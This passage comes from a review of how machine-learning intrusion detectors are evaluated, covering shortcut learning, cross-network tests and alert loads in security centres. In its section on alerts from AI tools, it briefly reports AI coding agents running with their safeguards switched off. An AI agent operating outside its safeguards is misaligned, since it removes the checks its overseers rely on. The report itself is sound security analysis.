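For example, if Q1 were 200 packets and Q3 were 300, the range would be 50 to 450. If the packet count in a ten-second window lies outside the range, the detector flags every packet in that window.

| Detector | AUC | Detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.001 | Detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
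| Packet count | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Arp and colleagues argued that this recording is too easy to justify a detector as complex as Kitsune, and that a simple comparison would have exposed the problem. They did not claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where the infection would probably make up a tiny part of the traffic, or that Kitsune can't detect other attacks.

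The comparison has limits. They chose the packet count after plotting it with the attack included, so a designer who had seen only benign traffic might not have chosen it. The result also doesn't show that Kitsune relied on packet counts, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. When a trivial method does badly, the complex detector may still depend on an artefact that the trivial method doesn't measure. Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector, for instance, did well on the 1999 DARPA data when they picked the right byte.

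### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

The Kitsune experiment was one of four case studies that accompanied Arp and colleagues' review of 30 security papers. They checked each paper for ten common pitfalls in applying machine learning. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. When the text was unclear, they decided in the paper's favour.

Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Unrepresentative data at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and leakage affected 73%. More than half at least partly confined their evaluation to the laboratory without discussing its practical limits. The base-rate fallacy was fully present in only 10%. Overall, the papers discussed the pitfall in 22% of cases.

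The reviewers also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors and received 49 replies, covering 13 of the 30 papers. Of those who replied, 92% agreed that laboratory-only evaluation is frequent in security papers, and 77% said the same of the base-rate fallacy. The respondents chose to answer and were giving opinions about the whole field, which may explain why 77% is so far above the 10% in the review. Only 46% thought the base-rate fallacy was easy to avoid.

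Four of the 30 papers concern network intrusion detection. The others cover subjects such as malware and flaws in program code. The percentages are therefore not estimates for intrusion detectors, but they suggest that the faults in intrusion detection tests are also common in related fields, even at the most selective conferences.

### Turning a trained model into a small tree

To find out what a model relies on, someone has to examine the model itself, which is hard when it is a large neural network or a forest of a hundred trees. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, a tool that imitates a trained model with one decision tree small enough to read. It works in six steps:

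1. Replace the labels in the training data with the model's own answers.
2. Draw a random sample of the data, typically 30%, and grow a decision tree on part of it.
3. Run the tree on the rest of the sample. Wherever it disagrees with the model, add another copy of the case, with the model's answer, so that later trees are more likely to get it right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times. Keep the tree with the highest fidelity, which for a classifier is the F1 score calculated with the model's answers as the truth.
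5. Cut this tree back to the few branches that handle the most cases.
6. Repeat the whole procedure about ten times and keep the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Fidelity measures agreement with the model, so a tree with high fidelity also copies the model's mistakes. Someone who knows network protocols then has to judge whether the tree's rules make sense.

One example was a neural network that detects whether traffic has passed through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel between machines. It reads 784 bytes from each session, and its designers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee produced a decision tree with only three checks, each on a single byte, that matched all of the network's decisions on the test data.

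None of the three bytes had anything to do with VPNs. All the non-VPN recordings contained Ethernet headers, which hold the hardware addresses of machines on a local network, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. Where the header was missing, the bytes after it shifted to earlier positions. Byte 49 therefore held a protocol number in most VPN sessions and part of a hardware address in the others.

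Jacobs and colleagues checked this explanation by overwriting bytes in the test data and running the neural network again:

| Bytes overwritten | F1 of the neural network |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| The three in the tree | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Overwriting the three bytes made no difference because the network could use other bytes that carried the same information. The tree had identified only one of many shortcuts. When features are redundant in this way, a tree can agree with a model on every case in a dataset and still use different features. An extracted tree is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by changing the traffic.

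### Shortcuts in three intrusion detectors

nPrintML is a method that turns each bit in the headers of a flow's first five packets into a feature, 4,480 in all, and selects a model automatically. On CIC-IDS2017 it had an F1 of 0.999. The tree that Trustee extracted began with bits of the time-to-live field, the router counter that also gave away attacks in the 1999 DARPA data. In CIC-IDS2017, the attacks came from outside the recorded network and the benign traffic from inside. Most attacks came from a machine running Kali Linux, which starts the counter at 64. The distributed flood came from Windows 8.1, which starts it at 128, so two bits were enough to identify that attack.

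Removing the counter did not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues deleted the counter and other prominent fields step by step, retraining the detector each time, until only the TCP options were left. Its F1 was still 0.990.

They also ran the original model on traffic from the University of California, Santa Barbara. It detected none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 14% of 1,366 port-scan flows, and correctly classified 81% of 1,337 benign flows. The signature detector Suricata supplied the labels, and flows without an alert counted as benign, so some labels are probably wrong. The campus attacks may also have differed from those in the benchmark. These figures therefore can't show how much of the failure the counter caused.

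The explanation for the missed scans is better supported, because Jacobs and colleagues examined the packets. Most scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, and the model had learned to recognise a scan by the lack of a second packet. On campus, most scanners also sent a reset packet to break off the connection, so the model missed their scans.

Another case concerned Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software. An attacker sends a short message that claims to be long, and a vulnerable server fills out its reply with data from its memory. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 identified this attack perfectly, although the test data held only three examples. The extracted tree first checked whether the longest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes, which is sensible because the attack draws oversized replies.

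When Jacobs and colleagues removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attack from other traffic almost as well, because the attacker had kept the connections open between messages. They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection once the server had leaked data, and the forest missed them all. These flows had about the same maximum packet length as the originals, so the tree's first split would presumably have caught them. The forest must have also depended on something else, most likely the timing. All 1,000 attacks used the same variation, so the result doesn't show how well the forest would detect Heartbleed attacks in general.

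The decision tree that Trustee extracted from Kitsune relied on packet volume over two time windows, which is evidence that the packet counter could not provide. The Mirai recording holds about 120,000 packets in its first 70 minutes and 640,000 in the remaining 50, or roughly 290 and 2,100 per ten seconds. Jacobs and colleagues spread out the messages that infected devices sent to find new victims, keeping the packet rate below set limits. As the volume fell, Kitsune's anomaly scores dropped to the level of benign traffic. Some benign packets also received unusually high scores, perhaps because the change had disturbed Kitsune's running statistics.

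High traffic volume is a real sign of a flood, so Kitsune's reliance on it is more defensible than nPrintML's use of the router counter. Kitsune would still miss an infection that spread slowly. It had trained only on benign traffic, so it can't have learned the difference between the two halves of the recording from labels. The attack produced so much traffic that one kind of statistic was enough to detect it.

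Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that finding no shortcut in an extracted tree does not prove the model uses none, because the tree may leave out the part that matters. The procedure also involves chance. When they skipped the last step and ran Trustee 50 times on the Heartbleed classifier, a few of the trees agreed with the rest only about 80% of the time. They examined seven models, chosen because the code and data were public, and warned that these do not represent the whole literature.

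### Local benign traffic and borrowed attacks

The new Heartbleed attacks changed a single setting. Apruzzese and colleagues made a larger change with XeNIDS, a framework that tests detectors on attacks recorded on other networks. They assume that benign traffic differs between networks but that an attack looks much the same on any of them. For example, an infected machine contacts its command server at intervals regardless of what nearby machines are doing. XeNIDS therefore takes benign flows from one home dataset in both training and testing, and only the attacks come from other networks.

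They used six datasets in two overlapping groups of four. In one group, different programs had produced the flow records, and in the other, a single program had. To limit artefacts, they reduced the records to 12 common features, replaced each address with a note of whether it was inside the network, and sorted port numbers into broad types. They trained a separate random forest for each type of attack. The table gives average F1 scores for denial-of-service attacks in the first group:

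| Home dataset | Its own attacks | Attacks from other networks, without retraining | After training on the other networks' attacks too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | none in the dataset | 38.1% | 99.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 98.5% | 40.7% | 99.9% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 99.9% | 49.4% | 99.7% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The exception, CIC-DDoS2019, supplies 18 of the group's 24 types of denial-of-service attack, so its detectors had trained on far more variety. Detectors trained on CTU-13, which contains only botnets, scored 98.1% on that dataset's botnets but 80.0% when the test included botnets from other networks.

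The results in the third column are probably optimistic. For each unfamiliar attack, Apruzzese and colleagues tried all the home detectors on some labelled examples of it and used the best one. An operator who meets an unknown attack has no such examples.

The false-alarm rate could not change in this test because the benign flows stayed the same. Apruzzese and colleagues chose this design deliberately, since they advise against moving a trained detector to another network because benign traffic varies too much from site to site. XeNIDS can therefore measure whether a detector handles new attacks, but not how many false alarms it would raise on another network.

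Their last experiment simulated an organisation that has recorded its own benign traffic but no attacks. The only attacks in the training data were borrowed from other datasets, and the detectors were tested on other flows from those same attacks. Every average F1 was at least 98.6%, and most were 99.9%. In one version of UNSW-NB15, detectors scored 83.4% on the dataset's own botnets but 99.9% on borrowed ones.

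Attack flows were thus easier to tell from benign flows when the two came from different networks, as one would expect if the detectors had learned to recognise the networks. Apruzzese and colleagues said that such high scores need investigation. They found a harmless explanation for the UNSW-NB15 result, which was that the borrowed botnets all came from one dataset in which they were easy to detect anyway. For the datasets with flow records from different programs, they compared the features that mattered most to each detector of one bot, Rbot. Most of these features differed between detectors, and the researchers could not rule out artefacts.

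Arp and colleagues showed how large this effect can be in an experiment with Android apps. They trained two malware detectors on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. Recall fell from 96% to 85% for one detector and from 88% to 73% for the other. In the data that mixed app stores, the web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app. Botnet researchers who merged honeypot recordings with campus traffic ran the same risk.

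Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that a network's owners settle the question by infecting some of their own machines and checking whether the detector detects the infections. The researchers could not run this test for datasets that other people had recorded, and Rbot's command servers no longer exist.

### Moving the whole detector

In other studies, both the benign traffic and the attacks change between training and testing. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, tested four classifiers this way, using four datasets from different networks. According to Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025), in *MAWIFLOW BENCHMARK*, the classifiers' scores were near-perfect when they were trained and tested on the same dataset but much lower when they were tested on a different one.

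The same fall occurs with other datasets and with detectors that are not classifiers. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was 95.08% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% accurate on ToN_IoT, which includes smart devices, but its performance dropped sharply when it moved from one dataset to the other. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reports a similar failure for small models on industrial devices. It also reviews an earlier test of unsupervised detectors, which learn without attack labels. Their detection performance dropped substantially on average when the dataset changed.

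These falls are hard to interpret because so much changes at once. The second dataset may differ in its users, attack tools, labelling rules, flow software and share of attacks. A model can fail just because one program records durations in seconds and another in milliseconds. The Heartbleed test changed only how the attacker closed connections, so its result is easier to interpret but covers only that change.

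Similar doubts have arisen about detectors for cars. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, compared five detectors on seven recordings of the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units, and found that performance could vary significantly from one recording to another. They left out a sixth method after trying to reproduce it. Its published results appeared to swap true positives and true negatives, which inflated the scores, and its authors confirmed the inconsistency.

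Large language models have general knowledge and need no training on a site's own data, but their results can still depend heavily on the data they are tested on. In *HIDBench*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on activity logs from individual computers, not on network traffic. One system's average precision was 0.84 on logs from an earlier DARPA exercise and 0.24 on noisier logs from a later one. Sun and colleagues also cut each log around a known attack, with a benign stretch of equal length before and after it, so the models never had to search through weeks of ordinary activity, as a deployed detector would. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

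### Ten years on one backbone link

A detector can also encounter unfamiliar traffic on the same network, because the traffic changes over time. To measure this, Schraven and colleagues built a benchmark called MAWIFlow from the MAWILab archive, which holds 15 minutes of traffic from a link between Japan and the United States for each day from 2007 to 2024. They converted the packets into flow records with CICFlowMeter and sampled about three million flows from each of three months: January 2011, 2016 and 2021.

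Nobody knows for certain which of these flows were attacks. MAWILab's labels come from four anomaly detectors, each run with three settings. A program groups alarms that cover overlapping traffic, and a statistical method accepts or rejects each group as an anomaly. Schraven and colleagues counted every labelled flow as an attack, including those in rejected groups, and all other flows as benign. A model trained on these labels learns to predict whether any of the detectors would have raised an alarm.

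The table shows how a random forest performed when trained and tested on data from the same period, with CIC-IDS2017 for comparison. The share of attacks and the false-alarm rate are calculated from the other published figures.

| Data | Share labelled as attacks | F1 | AUC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 20% | 0.997 | 0.9999 | 0.1% |
| January 2011 | 72% | 0.902 | 0.906 | 28% |
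| January 2016 | 56% | 0.856 | 0.902 | 24% |
| January 2021 | 74% | 0.893 | 0.903 | 33% |

The F1 scores on the backbone data look good only because most flows are labelled as attacks. A program that flagged every flow in the 2021 sample would have an F1 of 0.85, not far below the random forest's 0.89. The random forest flagged a third of the flows labelled benign, but some of those alarms may be correct because the labels are uncertain. Although the data contain real users' traffic, they can't provide a false-alarm rate that an operator could rely on.

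Schraven and colleagues then tested models trained on 2011 data on the 2021 sample. The random forest's AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.90 when it was trained on 2021 data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC of CNN-BiLSTM, a neural network that detects local patterns and then processes them as a sequence in both directions, fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79. They conclude that CNN-BiLSTM handles change better than the random forest, though they compared only these two models over time.

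The age of the training data alone does not explain the random forest's results. When trained on data from 2016, it had an AUC of 0.55 on the 2021 sample, lower than when trained on data from 2011. (The text gives the training year as 2021, evidently by mistake.) If traffic had drifted steadily away from its earlier state, the model trained on newer data should have done better. The 2016 sample has a lower share of labelled attacks, which suggests that it may be unusual. Changes in the traffic may also have altered what MAWILab's detectors flagged, and therefore what the labels mean.

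They rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, which may have added to the fall. If they rescaled each sample separately, the same flow duration would have a different value in each year, and the cutoffs in a decision tree would no longer fit. Leakage between flows of the same scan may also have made the same-year tests too easy. Testing on a different week of January 2021 would help separate that advantage from the effect of time.

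Adding older data helped little. The neural network did marginally better when Schraven and colleagues combined 2021 data with an older sample than with 2021 data alone, but it did worse when they combined all three years. With gaps of five and ten years between samples, the results also do not show how often an operator should retrain. Koumar and colleagues kept a traffic-forecasting model accurate on the Czech academic network by retraining it every 30 days, but they did not test an attack detector.

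### Training where the detector will run

An organisation that trains a detector on its own traffic may not care whether it would work elsewhere. Apruzzese and colleagues build this view into XeNIDS by always training on benign traffic from the home network. A model that learns the usual traffic of one company's backup server should raise fewer false alarms there, and its failure at another company doesn't matter to the first. On this view, a cross-network test matters mainly to a vendor that sells the same trained model to many customers.

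Local training handles benign traffic well but attacks less well. Few organisations have enough labelled attacks of their own to train a classifier. If they borrow attack recordings, the detector may learn to recognise where the recordings came from. If they stage attacks, it may learn patterns specific to their tools, as the random forest did with Heartbleed. That forest failed because the attacker closed a connection, which can happen on any network. Local training also has to continue as traffic changes, and somebody has to label the new data.

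Success on a second network can also mislead. A classifier that recognises attacks by the time-to-live (TTL) value of packets from a Kali Linux machine would work in any testbed where the attacks came from a Kali machine the same number of routers away. One that associates the standard SSH port with password guessing would work wherever nobody used SSH for anything else. The two Canadian benchmarks share many attack tools, so doing well on one after training on the other would be weak evidence that a classifier can detect attacks made with other tools. Success is stronger evidence when the second network has different attack machines, tools and recording software, because the two networks are less likely to share the same artefact.

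## Attack rates and false alarms in working security centres, 2022 to 2026

To calculate a detector's precision, researchers have to assume how often attacks occur and how many false alarms an operator can handle. Measurements of both have to come from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that receive and investigate an organisation's security alerts. SOCs rarely share their records, but since 2022 several research groups have interviewed analysts, counted alerts and tested ways to reduce their number.

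### How an alert moves through a SOC

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners at seven SOCs, most of which monitor other organisations' networks as a paid service. All seven followed a similar process. Tools such as intrusion detectors raise alerts, which a central SIEM (security information and event management) system usually collects along with system logs and background information such as vulnerability scan results. When the evidence fits a rule the analysts have written, the SIEM raises an alarm. An analyst investigates, for example by checking whether the activity is still going on and which programs were running on the server, then closes the alarm or escalates it to a colleague or the customer.

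This decision depends heavily on local knowledge. One team investigated a surge of ICMP traffic (diagnostic messages between network devices) before learning that someone had installed a new security tool. Another analyst checked customers' working hours because the team had once misread one customer's lack of traffic on Fridays. Analysts who serve outside customers also tend to escalate doubtful alarms for fear of looking incompetent or incurring a fine, so an escalated alarm does not prove that an attack took place.

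### What analysts call a false positive

Before the interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, only two of whom used tools based on machine learning. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 that most intrusion detectors produce an overwhelming number of alerts. One lead analyst put the share of false positives at 99%. Yet in earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, staff at security operations centres had not considered false positives a significant problem.

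Alahmadi and colleagues attributed the contradiction to the loose meaning of "false positive". Analysts distinguished alarms with no real security event behind them from benign triggers, which are correct matches on legitimate activity. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will correctly raise alerts at a company that has chosen to keep them for old software, and analysts still have to deal with those alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers and that the figure doesn't measure the quality of the detection technology.

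Benign triggers and false alarms can be hard to tell apart. One customer sold a kind of table whose name contained the words "drop table", which is also an SQL command that deletes part of a database. Every sale set off an alert for SQL injection. The rule correctly found the words, but there was no injection. The alert is a benign trigger if the rule is meant to find the words and a false alarm if it is meant to find attacks.

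The interviews also can't establish how common benign triggers are. The 99% figure was one analyst's impression, and the view that most such alarms are benign triggers came from similar recollections. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, mostly at security companies in Europe.

### Four years of alerts at a research computing centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which has more than 17,000 active users and a nine-person SOC. Between April 2018 and July 2022, NCSA's Zeek monitor and its custom rules produced 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days of data. The average was about 134,700 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, after the SOC had improved its rules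 and begun to block some sources automatically.

They sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the later period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Two SOC analysts helped the researchers check every type of alert for benign triggers, and they counted only clear cases. Security companies that the centre had hired to test its defences caused about 2.7 million, mostly while looking for a flaw in the Log4j logging software in early 2022. Another 1.4 million arose because the centre hosts websites for joint projects under other organisations' domain names, which can make a machine look compromised. The total also includes about 2.6 million notices that Zeek's own logging had failed. These aren't security events in any ordinary sense,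 and without them the share of benign triggers would be about 31% instead of 49%.

The share of failed attempts is also a minimum. Yang and colleagues counted an alert as an attempt only if the SOC's router had automatically blocked the source and they had found no benign explanation. Almost 97% of these alerts were for scans. Even so, they mistook a SOC member's undocumented test scanner for the most persistent attacker, active on 573 days. The unknown alerts may include more failed attempts, more benign triggers, genuine false alarms, and attacks that the SOC missed.

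Yang and colleagues do not expect the shares to hold for every SOC. NCSA runs parts of its network openly so that researchers around the world can log in, whereas most companies put their machines behind a strict firewall. The data also come from one source of alerts. Yang and colleagues couldn't obtain the SOC's other alerts, which came from software on individual computers, commercial tools and partner sites.

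### The attacks that succeeded

Eleven attacks succeeded between 2018 and 2022, and network alerts led the SOC to seven of them. The SOC could not detect the other four from network alerts. In each, an attacker took over a user's account and then used it for activity that did not look very unusual on the network, such as stealing a small amount of data or sending a few phishing emails. The account's owner, another team or another tool detected these attacks instead.

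Only three of the 11 attacks fall in the period covered by the table, and one of them caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. In November 2021 an attacker found a database server with an account that had no password, logged in at 3:42 a.m. and began downloading files two minutes later. Neither the login nor the downloads caused an alert. The first alert came when the server began to scan outside machines, and another 1,069 came from its attempts to log in to websites. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11 a.m. and cut the server off.

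Without that attacker's burst of alerts, the table would show 13 alerts from successful attacks, or about one in 1.1 million instead of one in 13,000. The 0.01% therefore depends mostly on how many alerts one intruder set off. The attack is easier to see when alerts are counted per host, because the server raised 1,100 in four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per host over the same length of time.

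### Why the base rate in traffic remains unknown

The 0.01% is a share of alerts, and it is the precision of NCSA's alert rules if only successful attacks count as true. The base rate is a share of all traffic, including traffic that raised no alert, so it cannot be calculated from alert counts without the detector's error rates. Suppose there is one true alert for every 10,000 false ones. By the earlier formula, the base rate is about one in 100,000 if the detection rate is ten times the false-alarm rate, and about one in ten million if the detection rate is a thousand times the false-alarm rate.

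A SOC would have to keep a record of all its traffic and know which parts were malicious to measure the base rate directly. NCSA deletes its connection logs, which are several orders of magnitude larger than its alert logs, after two years. Analysts investigate the traffic that the rules flag, so nobody labels the rest. The measured rate would also depend on what counts as one event. Zeek often condenses a scan of many machines into one alert, and when Yang and colleagues used the connection logs to list each target separately, the 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million.

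A SOC can count successful attacks more easily. NCSA had about one every five months, far fewer than the two intrusions a day that Axelsson assumed for a much smaller site. But it also averaged more than 6,800 alerts a day for failed attempts. Anyone estimating the base rate has to specify whether they are counting successful attacks or alerts for failed ones.

### Three kinds of alert under two labels

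Most benchmarks label traffic only as benign or malicious. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 identical requests that probe web servers for a known flaw. An attacker sends 901 of them and gets into one server, and a tester hired by the organisation sends the other 99. The same alerts have a precision of 90.1% if "malicious" means sent by an attacker, but 0.1% if it means that the attack succeeded.

The NCSA alerts show the same effect:

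| What counts as a true alert | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.008% |
| Successful attacks and failed attempts | 3,949,759 | 27.4% |
| The same, if all unknown alerts were attempts | 7,372,522 | 51.1% |
| Successful attacks, failed attempts and benign triggers | 11,006,771 | 76.3% |

The choice should depend on what happens after an alert. A router that blocks hostile addresses can act on a failed attempt, so the second row suits it. An analyst with thousands of alerts a day mainly needs to find the successful attacks. The last row shows how often the rules matched what they were written to match, which matters to the people who maintain the rules.

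The labels also affect training. Failed attempts and benign triggers look like attacks, so training a detector to classify them as malicious may produce even more irrelevant alerts, while training it to classify them as benign may make it miss the same pattern when an attack succeeds. Yang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks label successful attacks, failed attempts and benign triggers separately, and that evaluators test with noisy labels and with attack shares as low as 0.01%. They knew of no public benchmark that modelled both failed attempts and benign triggers. Engelen and colleagues had added an "attempted" category to CIC-IDS2017, but only for attack flows in which the attacker sent no data.

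### How false alarms affect the analyst

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the common belief that false alarms make analysts perform worse. The researchers recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mainly through computing mailing lists and security courses, and analysed the results of 51. Each participant judged 50 simulated alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. An employee might trigger a false alarm by using a virtual private network, which can make a login appear to come from elsewhere.

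One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. The researchers report these as false-alarm rates of 50% and 86%, but the percentages are shares of alarms, not of benign events.

| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of escalations | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

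The difference in true alarms escalated was not statistically significant. Precision fell sharply, mostly because a smaller share of the alarms were true. A typical participant in the first group wrongly escalated about a fifth of the false alarms. With the same error rates, a participant who saw seven true and 43 false alarms would escalate about six true and nine false ones, for a precision of about 39%. On average, both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that false alarms impaired judgment.

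The longer time is harder to explain this way. The researchers suggest that people who see few true alarms need longer to learn what one looks like. False alarms may also take longer to judge, but they did not check this.

The participants worked for less than an hour on one kind of alarm, so the results don't show what happens after months in a SOC where far more than 86% of alerts are irrelevant. The researchers cite an earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people missed more malicious emails when only 1% of emails were malicious.

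Even if analysts' judgment does not suffer, time limits how many alerts they can check. After automatic blocking, NCSA still had about 13,800 alerts a day. At the participants' pace of 16 to 21 seconds per alarm, a first look at each would take 60 to 82 hours, roughly a full working day for the whole nine-person team.

### Rules that raise fewer alerts

A SOC can reduce this load by improving the detectors. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) examined rules for the signature detector Suricata at a commercial SOC. At two customers, the rules produced about 30 million alerts in 390 days, while the SOC reported 42 incidents. The SOC counted an incident only if at least one step of an attack had succeeded, which excludes most failed attempts. About 80% of the rules that fired each raised fewer than one alert a day, and a small minority caused most of the work.

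One noisy rule flagged requests to the administration page of ColdFusion, a web application platform. Most of its alerts concerned servers that didn't run ColdFusion. The researchers proposed raising an alert only if the server's reply shows that it granted access. They also recommended limiting repeated alerts from one source, adding exceptions for known harmless software, and detecting the malicious behaviour itself where possible. For example, a rule that flags a general-purpose software component often used by malware will also flag legitimate programs that use it.

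An analyst at the SOC rewrote some of the noisiest rules along these lines. During 27 days on the live network, the new versions raised about 130 alerts a day, 98% fewer than the roughly 6,300 raised by the old ones. On the CIC-IDS2017 benchmark, the new rules detected the same successful attacks as the old ones. The benchmark includes few variants of each attack, so this is weaker evidence about what the new rules would miss.

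Some of the reduction also comes from counting differently. A rule that reports a scanner once a minute instead of at every request classifies the traffic the same way, although it saves the analyst work. Ignoring failed attempts can also discard early warnings. The attacker who broke into NCSA's database server had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier, causing an alert each time.

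Learned detectors need a similar way to tell whether an attack succeeded. Some flow records contain enough information for this. Hynek and colleagues, for example, used packet sizes to tell failed SSH logins from successful ones. But for many attacks on web applications, the evidence is in the contents of the server's reply, which flow records omit.

### Exclusions that stay in place

When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular program, user or address. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) analysed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules for computer and server logs. Maintainers had added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

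The proposed explanation is that maintainers usually review a rule because it has fired. An exclusion stops the rule from firing in a given situation, which removes the usual prompt for a review. Maintainers were no quicker to remove exclusions from rules that were the collection's only cover for an attack technique, although only 71 exclusions were on such rules.

Some exclusions are easy to abuse. If a rule ignores any program called updater.exe, an attacker can give malware that name. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an attacker without special privileges could abuse 64.1% of the file names and paths in exclusions in a similar way. They did not measure how many attacks escaped detection as a result.

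SigmaHQ is a shared library, so its history may differ from that of a SOC's private rules, and its rules apply to computer logs rather than network flows. The researchers used a program to identify exclusions, and about 83% of the changes it flagged were correct when checked against one person's labels. The same problem could still affect a learned detector if staff exempt its noisiest hosts.

### Alerts from AI tools

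New software introduces new harmless activity that triggers alerts. Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes alerts that SOCs receive when employees use AI tools. Programmers' AI agents open command shells, read stored passwords, download packages and create network tunnels, all of which an intruder might also do. Intezer sells an AI product for investigating alerts and took its figures from its customers' data.

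The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), a reprint of Intezer's text, reports that about 73,000 of 16.9 million alerts, or 0.43%, involved AI tools. Intezer classed 94.1% of these as noise and 5.8% as real risks without a break-in, such as an agent running with its safeguards switched off. About 15 of the 73,000, or 0.02%, came from real attacks.

According to Intezer, AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026. It gives the same percentage for their number and their share of all alerts, and both can be correct only if the total number of alerts stayed constant. The company has an interest in showing that alerts are multiplying, and nobody outside it has published a comparable count. Still, it is plausible that benign use of AI tools is triggering more alerts, and a detector trained on traffic from before these tools arrived lacks examples of this activity.

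### Can automated triage raise the alarm limit?

If software can sort alerts reliably, a SOC could accept a detector with more false alarms. Many SOCs already don't investigate every alert. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports a Prophet Security survey of 250 security professionals, who said that 28% of alerts go uninvestigated on average. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that more than half go uninvestigated each day, based on a Ponemon Institute study that Crogl commissioned. Prophet Security and Crogl both sell AI for investigating alerts. The gap between their figures suggests that neither is a reliable estimate for SOCs in general, but both indicate that staff time is already short.

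The most detailed evidence on automated triage comes from the security company Sophos. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe a system that learns from the decisions of the company's analysts. For each new alert, the system calculates how analysts have treated alerts of the same type, or alerts involving the same user or machine, both recently and over a longer period. A model then predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation, and the system closes the alert if that is unlikely enough.

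Over six months of live use, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and reduced the number shown to analysts by 61%, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. If the remaining alerts take no longer to judge than before, the same staff could handle about 2.6 times as many incoming alerts. This gain is useful but small compared with the differences between detectors, whose false-alarm rates can vary by a factor of a hundred or more.

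The number of missed attacks is less clear. In an earlier six-month dataset, analysts had investigated 13.5% of alerts. If the same share of the 3.1 million deserved investigation and the system closed 1.36% of those, it closed about 5,700 alerts that an analyst would have pursued. Many of these closures probably did no harm, because an investigation contained more than five alerts on average and the others could still reveal the incident. However, the system was trained and tested on the analysts' own decisions. If analysts habitually dismissed some kind of attack, the system would learn to dismiss it too, and its false-negative rate would not count those missed attacks.

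NCSA's automatic blocking handled 44.9% of alerts, which leaves room for about 1.8 times as many alerts in total. Benign triggers made up about two fifths of the alerts it handled, so automation that acts on alerts can also block legitimate sources.

A noisier detector may also make the triage software less accurate. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, tested DeepCASE, which groups alerts by what happened beforehand on the same machine. An analyst labels each group, and DeepCASE then applies the label to similar later alerts and passes unfamiliar ones to an analyst. The test data held 24.5 million Suricata alerts from five weeks without incidents at an educational institution, and 616 alerts from ten successful attacks that the researchers replayed.

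The researchers switched off noisy rules to make versions of the data with fewer irrelevant alerts, then varied other properties, such as dataset size, to separate their effects. The imbalance between irrelevant and attack alerts had by far the largest effect on a score that penalised both missed attacks and irrelevant alerts sent to analysts. DeepCASE performed worse as the number of irrelevant alerts increased. Switching off rules removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts without any machine learning.

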